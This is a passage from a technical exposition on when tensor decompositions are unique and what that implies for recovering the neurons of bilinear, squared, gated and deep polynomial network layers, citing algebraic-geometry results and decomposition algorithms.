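An n × n × n tensor has n³ entries. A rank-one term consists of three vectors with n entries each, but rescaling within the term makes two of these numbers redundant, which leaves 3n − 2 parameters. If r(3n − 2) exceeds n³, there are more unknowns than equations, and a generic sum of r terms has infinitely many decompositions. A generic sum can therefore have a unique decomposition only up to about n³/(3n − 2) terms, which is 87,495 for n = 512. The layer with 2,048 neurons has about 2.3 percent of that number.

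If the layer squares its hidden units instead, its tensor is symmetric in the two input modes. The tensor then has n²(n + 1)/2 distinct entries and each unit has 2n − 1 parameters, so the limit falls to 65,728 units.

A decomposition may not be unique even if it has fewer parameters than the polynomial has coefficients, because some of the parameters may be redundant. For example, a sum of two squares of linear forms in ten variables has 20 parameters, and a quadratic form in ten variables has 55 coefficients. But rotating the pair of linear forms by any angle leaves the sum unchanged, so there are infinitely many decompositions.

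### Tangent spaces and defective cases

Algebraic geometers study such redundancy through secant varieties. The r-th secant variety of the rank-one tensors consists of all sums of r rank-one tensors and the limits of such sums. Its expected dimension is r(3n − 2) or n³, whichever is smaller. If its actual dimension is lower, the variety is called defective, and a generic point on it has infinitely many decompositions.

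A lemma of Terracini's reduces the calculation of this dimension to linear algebra. Moving the vectors of a term a ⊗ b ⊗ c slightly changes the term in a direction of the form

a′ ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c + a ⊗ b ⊗ c′.

These directions form the tangent space at that term, which has dimension 3n − 2. By the lemma, the tangent space of the secant variety at a generic sum is the span of the tangent spaces at its r terms. If these r spaces are linearly independent, small movements of the terms cannot cancel out, so a generic sum has only finitely many decompositions. Usevich and colleagues apply the same link between dimension and finiteness to deep networks.

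For squares, the tangent spaces are not independent. The tangent space at l² consists of the products of l with any linear form, and the one at m² of the products of m with any linear form, so both contain lm. The shared direction corresponds to the rotation:

(l + εm)² + (m − εl)² = (1 + ε²)(l² + m²),

which differs from l² + m² only by a term in ε². The rotation problem of matrix factorization is thus a case of defectiveness.

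James Alexander and André Hirschowitz proved in 1995 which sums of powers of linear forms are defective. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, restate the theorem for a network with one output whose hidden units raise their inputs to a fixed power. The complete list is short:

| Inputs | Power | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 3 | 2 | 2 to n − 1 |
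| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 |

In the second row, the tangent spaces at the five fourth powers together span at most 14 dimensions, even though five fourth powers in three variables have 15 parameters and a quartic form in three variables has 15 coefficients. A quadratic form in three variables has six coefficients, so for any five vectors some nonzero quadratic form q vanishes at all of them. Its square q² vanishes there too, along with its first derivatives, so q² is orthogonal to all five tangent spaces in the standard pairing between quartic forms. The same argument explains the other two rows with fourth powers, where the quadratic forms have 10 and 15 coefficients and there are 9 and 14 vectors.

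Squares are the only infinite family on the list, which is a problem for a quadratic layer with a single output. Adding outputs helps, as in the examples with two interaction matrices, but the Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem then no longer applies. The tensor of a layer with squared hidden units is a sum of terms d ⊗ l ⊗ l, and geometers have only partly classified the defective cases of this format. *Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties Pᵐ × Pⁿ embedded by O(1,2) are non-defective* (2025) rules them out for four or more outputs if the number of inputs is large enough compared with the cube of the number of outputs, a condition that a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs is far from meeting.

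### From finitely many decompositions to one

A sum that is not defective can still have a second decomposition. For instance, a generic 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank six has exactly two decompositions over the complex numbers. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) examines the tangent spaces again to rule out a second decomposition.

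Let H be the span of the tangent spaces at the terms p₁, …, p_r of a generic sum, and suppose the sum has a second decomposition with terms q₁, …, q_r. By Terracini's lemma, H is also the span of the tangent spaces at the q terms. Changing the weights of the q terms slightly changes the sum but not H, because rescaling a term does not affect its tangent space. The new sum also has a decomposition close to the original p terms. We can choose the weights so that the new sum lies outside the span of the original p terms, and then at least some of these terms must change direction. As they move, their tangent spaces stay inside H. Therefore, if a second decomposition exists, H contains the tangent spaces along curves of rank-one tensors.

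The test for uniqueness looks for such curves:

1. Choose r random rank-one tensors and compute H.
2. Check that H has dimension r(3n − 2), which rules out defectiveness.
3. Find the linear equations that define H.
4. Use the second derivatives of these equations to check whether a rank-one tensor can move away from p₁ while its tangent space stays inside H. If it cannot, a generic sum of r terms has a unique decomposition.

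One successful random choice proves the result for almost all choices, because if the matrices in the test have full rank for one choice, they can lose rank only on a set of measure zero. To avoid rounding errors, Chiantini and his coauthors calculated with integers modulo a prime, usually 127. An integer matrix with full rank modulo a prime also has full rank over the complex numbers.

They ran the test on 75,993 tensor formats, covering every size up to 15,000 entries apart from the known exceptions. In each one, generic uniqueness holds for every number of terms below the parameter count. (If the count is a whole number, uniqueness usually fails at exactly that number.) The balanced exceptions are:

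| Format | Terms | Decompositions of a generic sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 3 | 5 | Infinitely many |
| n × n × 2 × 2 | 2n − 1 | Infinitely many |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 × 6 × 3 | 8 | 6 (expected) |
| 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 5 | 2 |

Uniqueness can also fail if one mode is much longer than the others. In an n₁ × n₂ × n₃ tensor, the second and third factors of each term form a rank-one matrix, and these matrices span a subspace of the n₂ × n₃ matrices. Once the number of terms r reaches n₂n₃ − n₂ − n₃ + 2, this subspace is large enough that it generally contains other rank-one matrices, and making the first mode longer does not remove them.

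This list of exceptions is conjectured to be complete for all sizes. For sums of powers, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven give a full answer in *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (2016). From degree three upwards, generic uniqueness holds for every number of terms below the count, with three exceptions where a generic form has two decompositions: nine cubes in six variables, eight fourth powers in four variables, and nine sixth powers in three variables. They also show that the positive results carry over from complex to real tensors.

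A limit of 15,000 entries includes cubes only up to 24 × 24 × 24. For n = 512 one needs a theorem, and Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2013), in *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors*, supply it. Extending work by Volker Strassen, they prove generic uniqueness for n × n × n tensors with up to

n³/(3n − 2) − n

terms, provided n is at least 4. For n = 512 that is 86,983, which falls short of the parameter count by only 512. A generic tensor T with 2,048 terms therefore has a unique decomposition.

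Later theorems by Casarotti and Mella, and by Massarenti and Mella, make it much easier to prove that a decomposition is unique once there are known to be finitely many. Roughly, if sums of r + 1 rank-one tensors are not defective and the parameter count allows r + 1 terms, then a generic sum of r terms has a unique decomposition. This is consistent with the exceptions that have two or six decompositions, because in each of them the parameter count does not allow another term. For a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor, for example, the count is 6.4, which allows six terms but not seven.

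### Certificates for a given decomposition

Generic theorems do not cover a set of measure zero, and training does not pick weights at random. It could well produce two neurons with the same output direction, which destroys uniqueness. To show why generic results are not enough, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven describe a test that classifies a decomposition as identifiable whenever the number of terms is lower than the parameter count. This test is right with probability one on randomly chosen factors, but it wrongly accepts a ⊗ a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b ⊗ a, which is not identifiable because its two terms share a vector in the third mode.

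A certificate is a proof that one given decomposition is unique. Chiantini and colleagues call a criterion effective if it certifies almost every decomposition in its range, so that it is inconclusive only on a negligible set.

Domanov and De Lathauwer derived criteria for third-order tensors from determinants, and proved that some of them are effective. The simplest applies when the vectors in one mode, say the cᵢ, are linearly independent. The decomposition is then unique if the only rank-one matrices in the span of the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ are multiples of those matrices. A matrix Σ tᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ has rank one or less exactly when all its 2 × 2 minors (the determinants of its 2 × 2 submatrices) are zero. Each minor is a sum over pairs of terms,

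Σ_{i<j} tᵢtⱼ · (a minor of aᵢ and aⱼ) · (a minor of bᵢ and bⱼ).

These products of minors form a matrix P with one column for each pair of terms. If the columns of P are linearly independent, every tᵢtⱼ must be zero, so at most one tᵢ is nonzero and the span contains no other rank-one matrices. Computing the rank of P shows whether its columns are independent.

The test shows that the four-term decomposition ten Berge and Sidiropoulos gave as a counterexample to Kruskal's conjecture is unique, because the six columns of P, one for each pair of terms, are linearly independent. In the non-unique variant, where the last b vector equals the last a vector, the column for the first and fourth terms equals the column for the first and second, so the test is inconclusive.

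When the c vectors are dependent, the criteria need minors of size r − rank(C) + 2, where C is the factor matrix of the third mode. With 2,048 terms in 512 dimensions, this size is at least 1,538, but a matrix with 512 rows has no minors larger than 512 × 512, so the criteria cannot prove uniqueness for the example layer. Even for small tensors, they fall well short of the generic limit. For 9 × 9 × 9 tensors, Kruskal's condition can prove uniqueness for up to 12 terms and Domanov and De Lathauwer's criteria for up to 13, while generic uniqueness holds for up to 29.

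At higher orders, merging modes lets Kruskal's condition prove uniqueness for more terms. Chiantini and colleagues generate a 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 tensor with 18 random terms. Its k-ranks are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 20, but the condition for order five requires 40. Merging the modes of dimension 5 and 4, and those of dimension 6 and 3, gives a 20 × 18 × 2 tensor with k-ranks 18, 18 and 2. These add up to 38, the sum required for 18 terms at order three. The paper proves that this method is effective throughout its range, although the parameter count for the same format gives 45 terms. Merging does not help with a third-order tensor, because it would leave only two modes.

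The tangent test can also certify that a particular decomposition is unique if one can show that the tensor is a nonsingular point of the secant variety. Chiantini and colleagues used it to certify a 5 × 5 × 5 tensor of rank seven that neither Kruskal's condition nor Domanov and De Lathauwer's criteria could certify. But proving nonsingularity requires equations for the secant variety, and mathematicians know suitable ones only for low ranks.

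### An algorithm that goes beyond n terms

Finding an unknown decomposition is even harder. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for generic n × n × n tensors with nearly 2n terms. The algorithm first flattens the tensor by rearranging its entries into a matrix.

Strassen found an early flattening of this kind. Take three slices T₁, T₂ and T₃ along the first mode and arrange them, with signs, in a 3n × 3n matrix M with block rows

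(0, T₃, −T₂), (−T₃, 0, T₁), (T₂, −T₁, 0).

For a single term a ⊗ b ⊗ c, each slice is an entry of a times the matrix bcᵀ, and M has rank two because every nonzero antisymmetric 3 × 3 matrix has rank two. For r generic terms, the ranks add up to 2r as long as r is at most 3n/2, so half the rank of M gives the number of terms up to that limit. Koszul-Young flattenings use more slices. With 2p + 1 slices, the matrix is large enough for up to (2p + 1)n/(p + 1) terms, which is 3n/2 for p = 1, 5n/3 for p = 2, and approaches 2n as p grows.

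The algorithm then recovers the terms as follows:

1. Build the flattening M from 2p + 1 slices and compute the span of its columns.
2. Keep only the vectors in this span that are zero in certain fixed rows. For generic factors, few enough terms and enough slices, what remains is the span of the matrices dᵢbᵢᵀ, where dᵢ contains the first p + 1 entries of aᵢ.
3. Find the rank-one matrices in this smaller span, which gives every dᵢ and bᵢ up to scale.
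4. Repeat the first three steps with the second and third modes exchanged, to get every dᵢ together with cᵢ.
5. Pair each bᵢ with the cᵢ that comes with the same dᵢ.
6. Solve a system of linear equations for the complete vectors aᵢ.

The third step uses an algorithm by Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) describes it as simultaneous diagonalisation of a larger tensor built from the original. The algorithm succeeds if a matrix like P above has independent columns.

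For any fixed ε > 0 and large enough n, the whole algorithm provably finds up to (2 − ε)n generic terms. "Large enough" matters here. With q slices, where q is at least 18, the explicit guarantee covers

2n(1 − 4/q) − q³/4

terms. For n = 512 this is negative, and it does not exceed n until n is about 2,600. The algorithm may still succeed on smaller tensors, since Kothari, Moitra and Wein also list conditions, all checkable in polynomial time, that guarantee success and uniqueness for a particular decomposition. Merely counting the terms is easier. For n = 512 and nine slices, their theorem covers up to 787 generic terms, slightly more than Kruskal's 767, but M already has 64,512 rows. The analysis also assumes exact arithmetic, and they leave the effect of noise to future work.

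### Unique, but with no efficient method known

For generic n × n × n tensors, decompositions are thus unique up to roughly n²/3 terms, but the known efficient algorithms work only up to 2n terms. For n = 512, these limits are almost 87,000 and 1,024, and the layer with 2,048 neurons falls between them.

Kothari and colleagues prove that the ranks of Koszul-Young-type flattenings cannot add up beyond 2n terms. For linear flattenings in general, the limit is at most 6n + 2, or 3,074 for n = 512, so a better linear flattening might still cover 2,048 neurons, although nobody has found one. If the entries of the flattening are polynomials of a fixed degree in the entries of the tensor, the limit is still a constant times n. An algorithm based on a different principle might avoid these limits.

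Tensors with random factors are much easier to decompose than tensors with generic ones. If the vectors are drawn independently from a distribution such as a Gaussian, efficient algorithms can handle about n^1.5 terms, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is around 11,600 for n = 512. These algorithms rely on random vectors in high dimensions being nearly perpendicular, which makes the terms show up as peaks of the function T(x, y, z) = Σ T_ijk xᵢyⱼz_k over unit vectors. Trained weights can be strongly correlated between neurons, in which case the peaks may not match the terms.

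A longer mode also closes the gap. For generic n₁ × n₂ × n₃ tensors, Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm finds up to

min{(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)/4, n₃}

terms. If the layer had 2,048 outputs instead of 512, this would cover all of its neurons, because the first expression is about 65,000.

Fourth-order tensors are easier too, since we can flatten an n × n × n × n tensor into an n² × n² matrix and search its column span for vectors with rank-one structure. Algorithms that do this, such as FOOBI, provably recover a number of generic terms proportional to n². *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (Wang, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead uses power iteration to extract the terms one at a time. This method allows up to (n − 1)² terms for general fourth-order tensors, but only n for third-order ones, including those of layers with squared hidden units.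 For fully symmetric fourth-order tensors in n + 1 dimensions, *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (2025) proves that its algorithm works for up to 2n + 1 terms and conjectures that it works for up to a number proportional to n².

We lack an efficient way to certify that the decomposition in the weights of a trained layer with 2,048 neurons is the only one. A weaker check is to test whether the tangent spaces at the trained neurons are linearly independent. If they are, any continuous change to the neurons other than rescaling changes T. This rules out rotations like the one between two squares, but not a separate decomposition elsewhere.

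## Recovering the two factors of each neuron in a bilinear layer

The tensor T of a wide bilinear layer generically has a unique decomposition, but the layer's function determines only the symmetrised tensor S. The neurons therefore count as features of the function only if S alone determines their vectors.

### Two squares with a common output vector

Let a = (l + r)/2 and b = (l − r)/2 for each neuron. The matrix that the neuron contributes to S is then

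½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ) = aaᵀ − bbᵀ,

so a layer with h neurons gives S as a sum of 2h rank-one terms, dᵢ ⊗ aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ and −dᵢ ⊗ bᵢ ⊗ bᵢ. The repeated output vectors keep the k-rank of the output mode at 1, and that of each input mode is at most 2h, so the three add up to at most 4h + 1. Kruskal's theorem requires 4h + 2 for 2h terms, so its condition fails for every bilinear layer, however many inputs the layer has.

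The decomposition into 2h terms is in fact never unique. For any number t, replace a and b by

a′ = cosh(t)a + sinh(t)b and b′ = sinh(t)a + cosh(t)b.

Since cosh²(t) − sinh²(t) = 1, a′a′ᵀ − b′b′ᵀ equals aaᵀ − bbᵀ. We can choose any real t for each neuron separately, so there are infinitely many decompositions.

But this freedom does no damage to l and r. Adding and subtracting the new vectors gives

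a′ + b′ = eᵗl and a′ − b′ = e⁻ᵗr,

so changing t only rescales the neuron's input vectors. Rewriting x₁x₂ as 2x₁ · ½x₂, for instance, corresponds to eᵗ = 2. An ordinary rotation, which preserves a sum of two squares, would have turned both vectors.

A neuron's rank-two matrix also determines its pair of input vectors {l, r} up to scale, though not which vector is which. Any way of writing the neuron's quadratic form as p² − q² factors it as (p + q)(p − q), and a polynomial has only one factorisation into linear forms, up to order and scale.

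To compute the pair, take the positive eigenvalue λ of the matrix with its unit eigenvector p, and the negative eigenvalue −μ with its unit eigenvector q. Then l and r are proportional to √λp + √μq and √λp − √μq. Consider the neuron

(x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ + 3x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

The leading eigenvector is about (0.63, 0.77), which isn't parallel to either factor, (1, 1) or (2, 3), but the formula recovers both. Unlike the eigenvectors, the factors are covariant under every invertible change of basis.

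Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) point out in *CP-MLPs* that a neuron with non-parallel input vectors always contributes one positive and one negative square. A single real neuron therefore cannot compute x₁² + x₂².

### Block term decompositions

The remaining problem is to split S into the contributions of the neurons. Lieven De Lathauwer introduced block term decompositions for problems of this kind in signal processing. A term of multilinear rank (1, L, L) is the outer product of a vector and a matrix of rank L, and the three numbers are the dimensions it spans in the three modes. A neuron contributes a term of multilinear rank (1, 2, 2) if l and r are not parallel, and one of multilinear rank (1, 1, 1) if it squares a single projection. A block term decomposition is unique if any other decomposition with the same rank bounds differs only in the order of the terms and in how scale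 is divided between the vector and the matrix of each term.

Merging terms into blocks can restore uniqueness. *On Uniqueness and Computation of the Decomposition of a Tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) gives the example of a 3 × 3 × 5 tensor with five generic rank-one terms, which has exactly six decompositions. If two of the terms share a first-mode vector and count as one block, the decomposition becomes unique.

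De Lathauwer's basic theorem applies under the same conditions as Rhodes' result on S: no two output vectors are proportional, and the 2h input vectors are linearly independent. The theorem guarantees that the blocks themselves are unique, and simultaneous diagonalisation finds them. Take a layer with four inputs and two neurons,

y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and y₂ = x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄.

Multiplying the interaction matrix of y₂ by the inverse of y₁'s matrix gives diag(1, 1, 2, 2). Each eigenvalue occurs twice, so both blocks have rank two, and the eigenspaces are the (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) planes. The combinations 2y₁ − y₂ and y₂ − y₁ isolate the blocks x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, which we can factor.

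A second theorem of De Lathauwer's relaxes the requirement of linear independence by counting whole neurons, as Kruskal's theorem counts columns. Let k′ be the largest number such that the input vectors of any k′ neurons are linearly independent, and let k_D be the k-rank of the output vectors. If

k_D + 2k′ ≥ 2h + 2,

then S determines the output vectors up to order and scale. If the output vectors are also linearly independent, S determines the blocks as well. With 512 inputs, k′ is at most 256, so with 512 outputs the condition can hold for up to 510 neurons.

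### Later conditions and realistic widths

Domanov and De Lathauwer's own method takes a weighted sum of the tensor's slices along an input mode, with weights given by a vector f. For a bilinear layer, this sum is half the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, evaluated at x = f. If l·f = r·f = 0 for every neuron except one, only that neuron responds to small changes in the input around f, and the matrix has rank one. Its columns are then multiples of that neuron's output vector.

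The algorithm finds such inputs by setting all 2 × 2 minors of the combined slice to zero, which gives quadratic equations in f. It then sorts the solutions into one subspace per block. In the exact case, it does not need the number of blocks or their ranks in advance. In a test with noise, it was given the number of blocks and the total rank, and had to find the individual ranks. For 100 random 3 × 8 × 8 tensors with blocks of ranks 2, 3 and 4, it found the right ranks in 63 cases at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, and in at least 99 at 35 decibels and above.

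An input that zeroes both factors of every neuron but one must satisfy 2(h − 1) linear equations, so it is only certain to exist if 2(h − 1) is less than n. The method therefore improves very little on De Lathauwer's basic theorem for a bilinear layer. The same paper reports much larger gains for tensors with one long mode. For an 8 × 8 × 50 tensor with one block of rank two and otherwise rank-one terms, the method raises the number of terms with guaranteed generic uniqueness from 8 to 48. A bilinear layer cannot benefit from a long input mode in this way, because its two input modes have the same length.

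Yang (2013), in *On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions*, gives generic conditions that also require 2h ≤ n, except in a special case with only two blocks. He states a much weaker condition for having finitely many decompositions, but it seems to be wrong. Domanov and De Lathauwer describe 2 × 8 × 7 tensors, built from three blocks of rank three, that satisfy this condition but have infinitely many decompositions. Those tensors have 112 entries and the blocks have 111 parameters, so having fewer parameters than entries does not guarantee finitely many decompositions for blocks either.

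The table applies these results to layers of two sizes, each with as many outputs as inputs. In transformers, such layers would often have 2,048 and 3,072 neurons.

| Result | Main requirement for n inputs, m outputs and h neurons | Largest h for n = m = 512 | Largest h for n = m = 768 | Valid for symmetric blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Lathauwer, independent input vectors | 2h ≤ n | 256 | 384 | Yes |
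| De Lathauwer, count of whole neurons | h ≤ m and h ≤ n − 2 (n even) | 510 | 766 | Yes |
| Yang | 2h ≤ n | 256 | 384 | Not as stated |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer, eigenvalue method | 2h − 1 ≤ n and h ≤ m | 256 | 384 | Yes |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer, independent output vectors | h ≤ m and h ≤ (n − 2)² | 512 | 768 | Not as stated |

The last column matters because a generic theorem about blocks allows any matrix of rank two, whereas the matrices in S are symmetric. Symmetric matrices have measure zero among all matrices, so they could all be exceptions to the theorem. Conditions checked directly on the given vectors avoid this problem.

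These results cover narrow layers, but none covers a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs. For narrow layers, one can check the conditions on the trained weights rather than rely on a generic guarantee.

### Wide layers with generic weights

A theorem from algebraic geometry goes much further. *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) considers sums of terms from any family that is closed under a group of transformations, such as changes of basis. The neurons of a bilinear layer form such a family, because changing the basis of the inputs or outputs turns a term d ⊗ ½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ) into another term of the same form. The paper does not mention bilinear layers.

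A neuron has

N = m + 2n − 2

parameters, because two of its m + 2n numbers only rescale its vectors against each other. The tensors S fill a space of dimension M = mn(n + 1)/2. By the theorem, the tangent spaces at h generic neurons are linearly independent if

h ≤ M/N − N.

The proof adds neurons one at a time and tracks the overlap between the span of their tangent spaces and the tangent space at one further generic neuron. Suppose the overlap is nonzero and adding another neuron does not enlarge it. One can then exchange the neurons one by one for different ones without changing the overlap, so the span contains the same nonzero subspace whichever neurons one picks. Every change of basis must preserve this subspace, and the only nonzero subspace they all preserve is the whole space, so the tangent spaces already span it. Once an overlap appears, it must therefore grow with every new neuron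 until the space is filled, and it can grow at most N times. Filling the space takes at least M/N neurons, so the first overlap cannot come much before M/N − N neurons.

This gives finitely many decompositions. The theorem of Massarenti and Mella then implies that the decomposition is unique when the layer has at least one fewer neuron, provided that only finitely many neurons, up to scale, share the same tangent space. With two or more outputs, each tangent space belongs to just one neuron, up to scale. If we combine the outputs with weights orthogonal to the neuron's output vector d, the tangent space shrinks to the multiples of the neuron's quadratic form, so we can recover both d and the form.

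For n = m = 512, N is 1,534 and M is 67,239,936, so generic weights are unique, up to the trivial changes, for as many as 42,298 neurons. For n = m = 768, the limit is 96,214. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs and four times as many neurons, the result applies when there are at least 41 inputs. The result holds over the complex numbers and carries over to almost all real weights. *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models* (2026) uses the same theorem to study the identifiability of a statistical model.

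Fewer neurons can be recovered uniquely when a layer has few outputs. With 512 inputs and ten outputs, as in a digit classifier, S has 1,313,280 independent entries and each neuron has 1,032 parameters. A layer with 2,048 neurons then has more parameters than the function has coefficients, so infinitely many sets of neurons compute the same function. For a layer with these dimensions, Blomenhofer and Casarotti's bound guarantees uniqueness for up to 239 neurons, while De Lathauwer's basic theorem guarantees it for up to 256.

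### Neurons that share a vector

If two neurons have proportional output vectors, a case that the generic theorem leaves out, we can only recover their sum. For example,

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)(x₃ − x₄)

is also (x₁ + x₄)(x₁ − x₄) + (x₃ + x₂)(x₃ − x₂), because both equal x₁² − x₂² + x₃² − x₄². Arefin and colleagues prove that the smallest number of bilinear neurons for a quadratic form is the number of its positive or of its negative eigenvalues, whichever is larger. Here that number is two, so even the shortest sum is not unique.

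Sharing an input vector is just as damaging, even if the output vectors differ. Suppose that one neuron writes x₁x₂ in the direction d₁ and another writes x₁x₃ in the direction d₂. Their joint output is also

½(d₁ + d₂)x₁(x₂ + x₃) + ½(d₁ − d₂)x₁(x₂ − x₃),

which comes from two different neurons. Domanov and De Lathauwer restate a necessary condition that detects this: in a unique decomposition, any combination of two or more of the matrices must have a higher rank than each matrix in it. The forms x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ violate it, because their sum x₁(x₂ + x₃) still has rank two. A layer in which one direction gates several others would contain many such groups. S would still contain the product of x₁ with a matrix that maps x₂ and x₃ to the outputs, but the split of that matrix into neurons would be as arbitrary as any matrix factorization.

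### Layers that square a single projection

If each neuron squares one projection, its term d ⊗ l ⊗ l is already symmetric and has rank one, so the CP theorems, including Kruskal's, apply directly. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, Blomenhofer and Casarotti's bound for this format gives generic uniqueness for up to 64,704 neurons. Arefin and colleagues note that squared ReLU gives the same kind of term within any region of inputs where the same units are active.

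Rewriting a bilinear layer with squared units does not provide this advantage. Each bilinear neuron would become two squared units with the same output vector, which brings back the original problem. A squared layer also needs more units for some functions. For a quadratic form with three positive and two negative eigenvalues, Arefin and colleagues count five squared units but only three bilinear ones.

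### Gated layers and the published theorems

There seems to be no published theorem on the identifiability of bilinear or gated layers. The nearest results are for networks with one projection per neuron (*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) and for attention without normalisation (*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, 2024). The limit of 42,298 neurons follows from Blomenhofer and Casarotti's theorem but does not appear in their paper.

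A similar argument works for SwiGLU, the gated layer of many language models, if it has no biases. Each neuron multiplies r·x by the Swish function of l·x, where Swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e⁻ᶻ. Arefin and colleagues study such layers through their Taylor expansions. Near zero, a SwiGLU neuron computes

½(l·x)(r·x) + ¼(l·x)²(r·x) + …

times its output vector. The quadratic part is half a bilinear layer with the same vectors, so for generic weights it determines every pair {l, r}. The cubic part contains the gate vector l twice and r once, which shows which is the gate and fixes its length. Contributions from different neurons cannot cancel in the cubic part, because their derivatives lie in the linearly independent tangent spaces of the quadratic part.

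For generic weights, the only remaining freedoms are therefore the known symmetries of a gated layer, which are reordering the neurons and rescaling r against d. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) and *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) also describe how the activation removes the other symmetries.

Some interpretability work relies on these vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons into six classes by which of their gate, linear input and output vectors are parallel or perpendicular. If the weights are unique, this classification describes the function, given an inner product on the residual stream. One could classify neurons in a bilinear layer the same way, but without distinguishing the gate from the linear input.

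### Blocks as units of interpretation

A block can contain several neurons. If they all write to the same output direction, one can treat them as one feature, however high the rank of their combined matrix. This is an argument for preferring blocks to CP terms, which split such a group into arbitrary pieces. It is also an argument for preferring them to a Tucker decomposition, which multiplies a small core tensor by one matrix in each mode and so mixes the output directions as well as the input vectors. A block term decomposition mixes only input vectors, and only within a block.

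The argument is convincing for neurons that share an output vector, since the function does not determine how to separate them. However, a block of rank above two no longer has a unique pair of factors. It gives only a quadratic form, and identifying directions within that form requires eigenvectors and hence an inner product. Neurons that share an input vector need the opposite grouping, with the single vector on the input side and a matrix connecting the other input to the output. A trained layer could contain both kinds of group, and the uniqueness theorems for blocks with their single vector in the output mode do not cover this mixture.

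## When a deep polynomial network's function determines its weights

A deep network reveals only the composition of its layers. Two networks might have different first layers and second layers that make up for the difference, so uniqueness has to be proved again for the whole stack. Most of the theory concerns networks simpler than stacked bilinear layers. They alternate weight matrices with an activation that raises each hidden unit to a fixed power:

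f(x) = W_L ρ(W_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(W₁x))),

where ρ replaces every entry z by zʳ. The network has d₀ inputs, hidden layers of widths d₁ to d_{L−1}, and d_L outputs. The exponent may differ from layer to layer.

As with squared units, the network's function stays the same if we reorder the units of a hidden layer, or if we multiply a unit's incoming weights by α and its outgoing weights by α⁻ʳ. Two settings of the weights are equivalent if such changes turn one into the other. An architecture is globally identifiable if a generic function it computes comes from only one setting, up to equivalence, and finitely identifiable if it comes from finitely many, up to equivalence.

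### One hidden layer

Let vᵢ be the i-th row of W₁ and uᵢ the i-th column of W₂. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ uᵢ(vᵢ·x)ʳ,

which corresponds to the tensor Σ uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ vᵢ with r copies of vᵢ. This tensor has order r + 1 and is symmetric in its last r modes. Each hidden unit supplies one rank-one term, so the weights are unique exactly when this partially symmetric CP decomposition is.

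Kruskal's condition for d₁ terms at order r + 1 reads

k(W₂) + r·k(W₁ᵀ) ≥ 2d₁ + r,

where k is the k-rank. Moving r to the left gives r(k(W₁ᵀ) − 1) ≥ 2d₁ − k(W₂). Generic matrices have the largest k-ranks their sizes allow, so Usevich and colleagues obtain global identifiability whenever

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, 2,048 hidden units need an exponent of 8. Dimension arguments from algebraic geometry cover this width even with an exponent of 2, but with an exponent of 8, standard algorithms can also compute the weights in polynomial time. A network with a single output always needs an exponent of at least 3, because rotating a sum of squares changes the weights but not the function.

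### Reducing a deep network to pairs of layers

The functions that an architecture can compute form its neuromanifold. Its neurovariety is the smallest set defined by polynomial equations that contains all of these functions. Each hidden unit has one redundant scaling factor, so the dimension of the neurovariety is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Usevich and colleagues show that a network is finitely identifiable exactly when the dimension equals this bound. One can test this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output's coefficients with respect to the weights. If its rank reaches the bound at one setting of the weights, it does so at almost every setting.

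If two consecutive layers have several representations, so does the whole network, since one can replace that pair without changing the other layers. The first submitted version of the paper also claimed the converse, but the published version gives a counterexample with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, one output and cubes as activations. Kruskal's condition requires an exponent of at least 3 for the first pair of layers and 2.5 for the second, so both pairs satisfy it. But the network has 18 weights, or 12 parameters after accounting for the rescaling of its six hidden units, and its output is a form of degree nine in two variables, which has only ten coefficients. A generic function of this network therefore has infinitely many representations.

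The second pair of layers in this network receives three inputs, but all three are cubic polynomials in the same two variables. The localisation theorem of Usevich and colleagues accounts for this by replacing the number of inputs d_{ℓ−1} to the pair around hidden layer ℓ with the smallest of the widths d₀ to d_{ℓ−1}. If every pair is finitely identifiable with its inputs reduced in this way, the deep network is finitely identifiable. The second pair in the counterexample is therefore tested with two inputs and fails, because a sum of three cubes of linear forms in two variables has six parameters, while a cubic form in two variables has four coefficients.

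The proof adds one layer at a time.

1. Assume that the network up to the last hidden layer is finitely identifiable. Let q be the vector of polynomials that enters the last activation, so that the output is W_L ρ(q).
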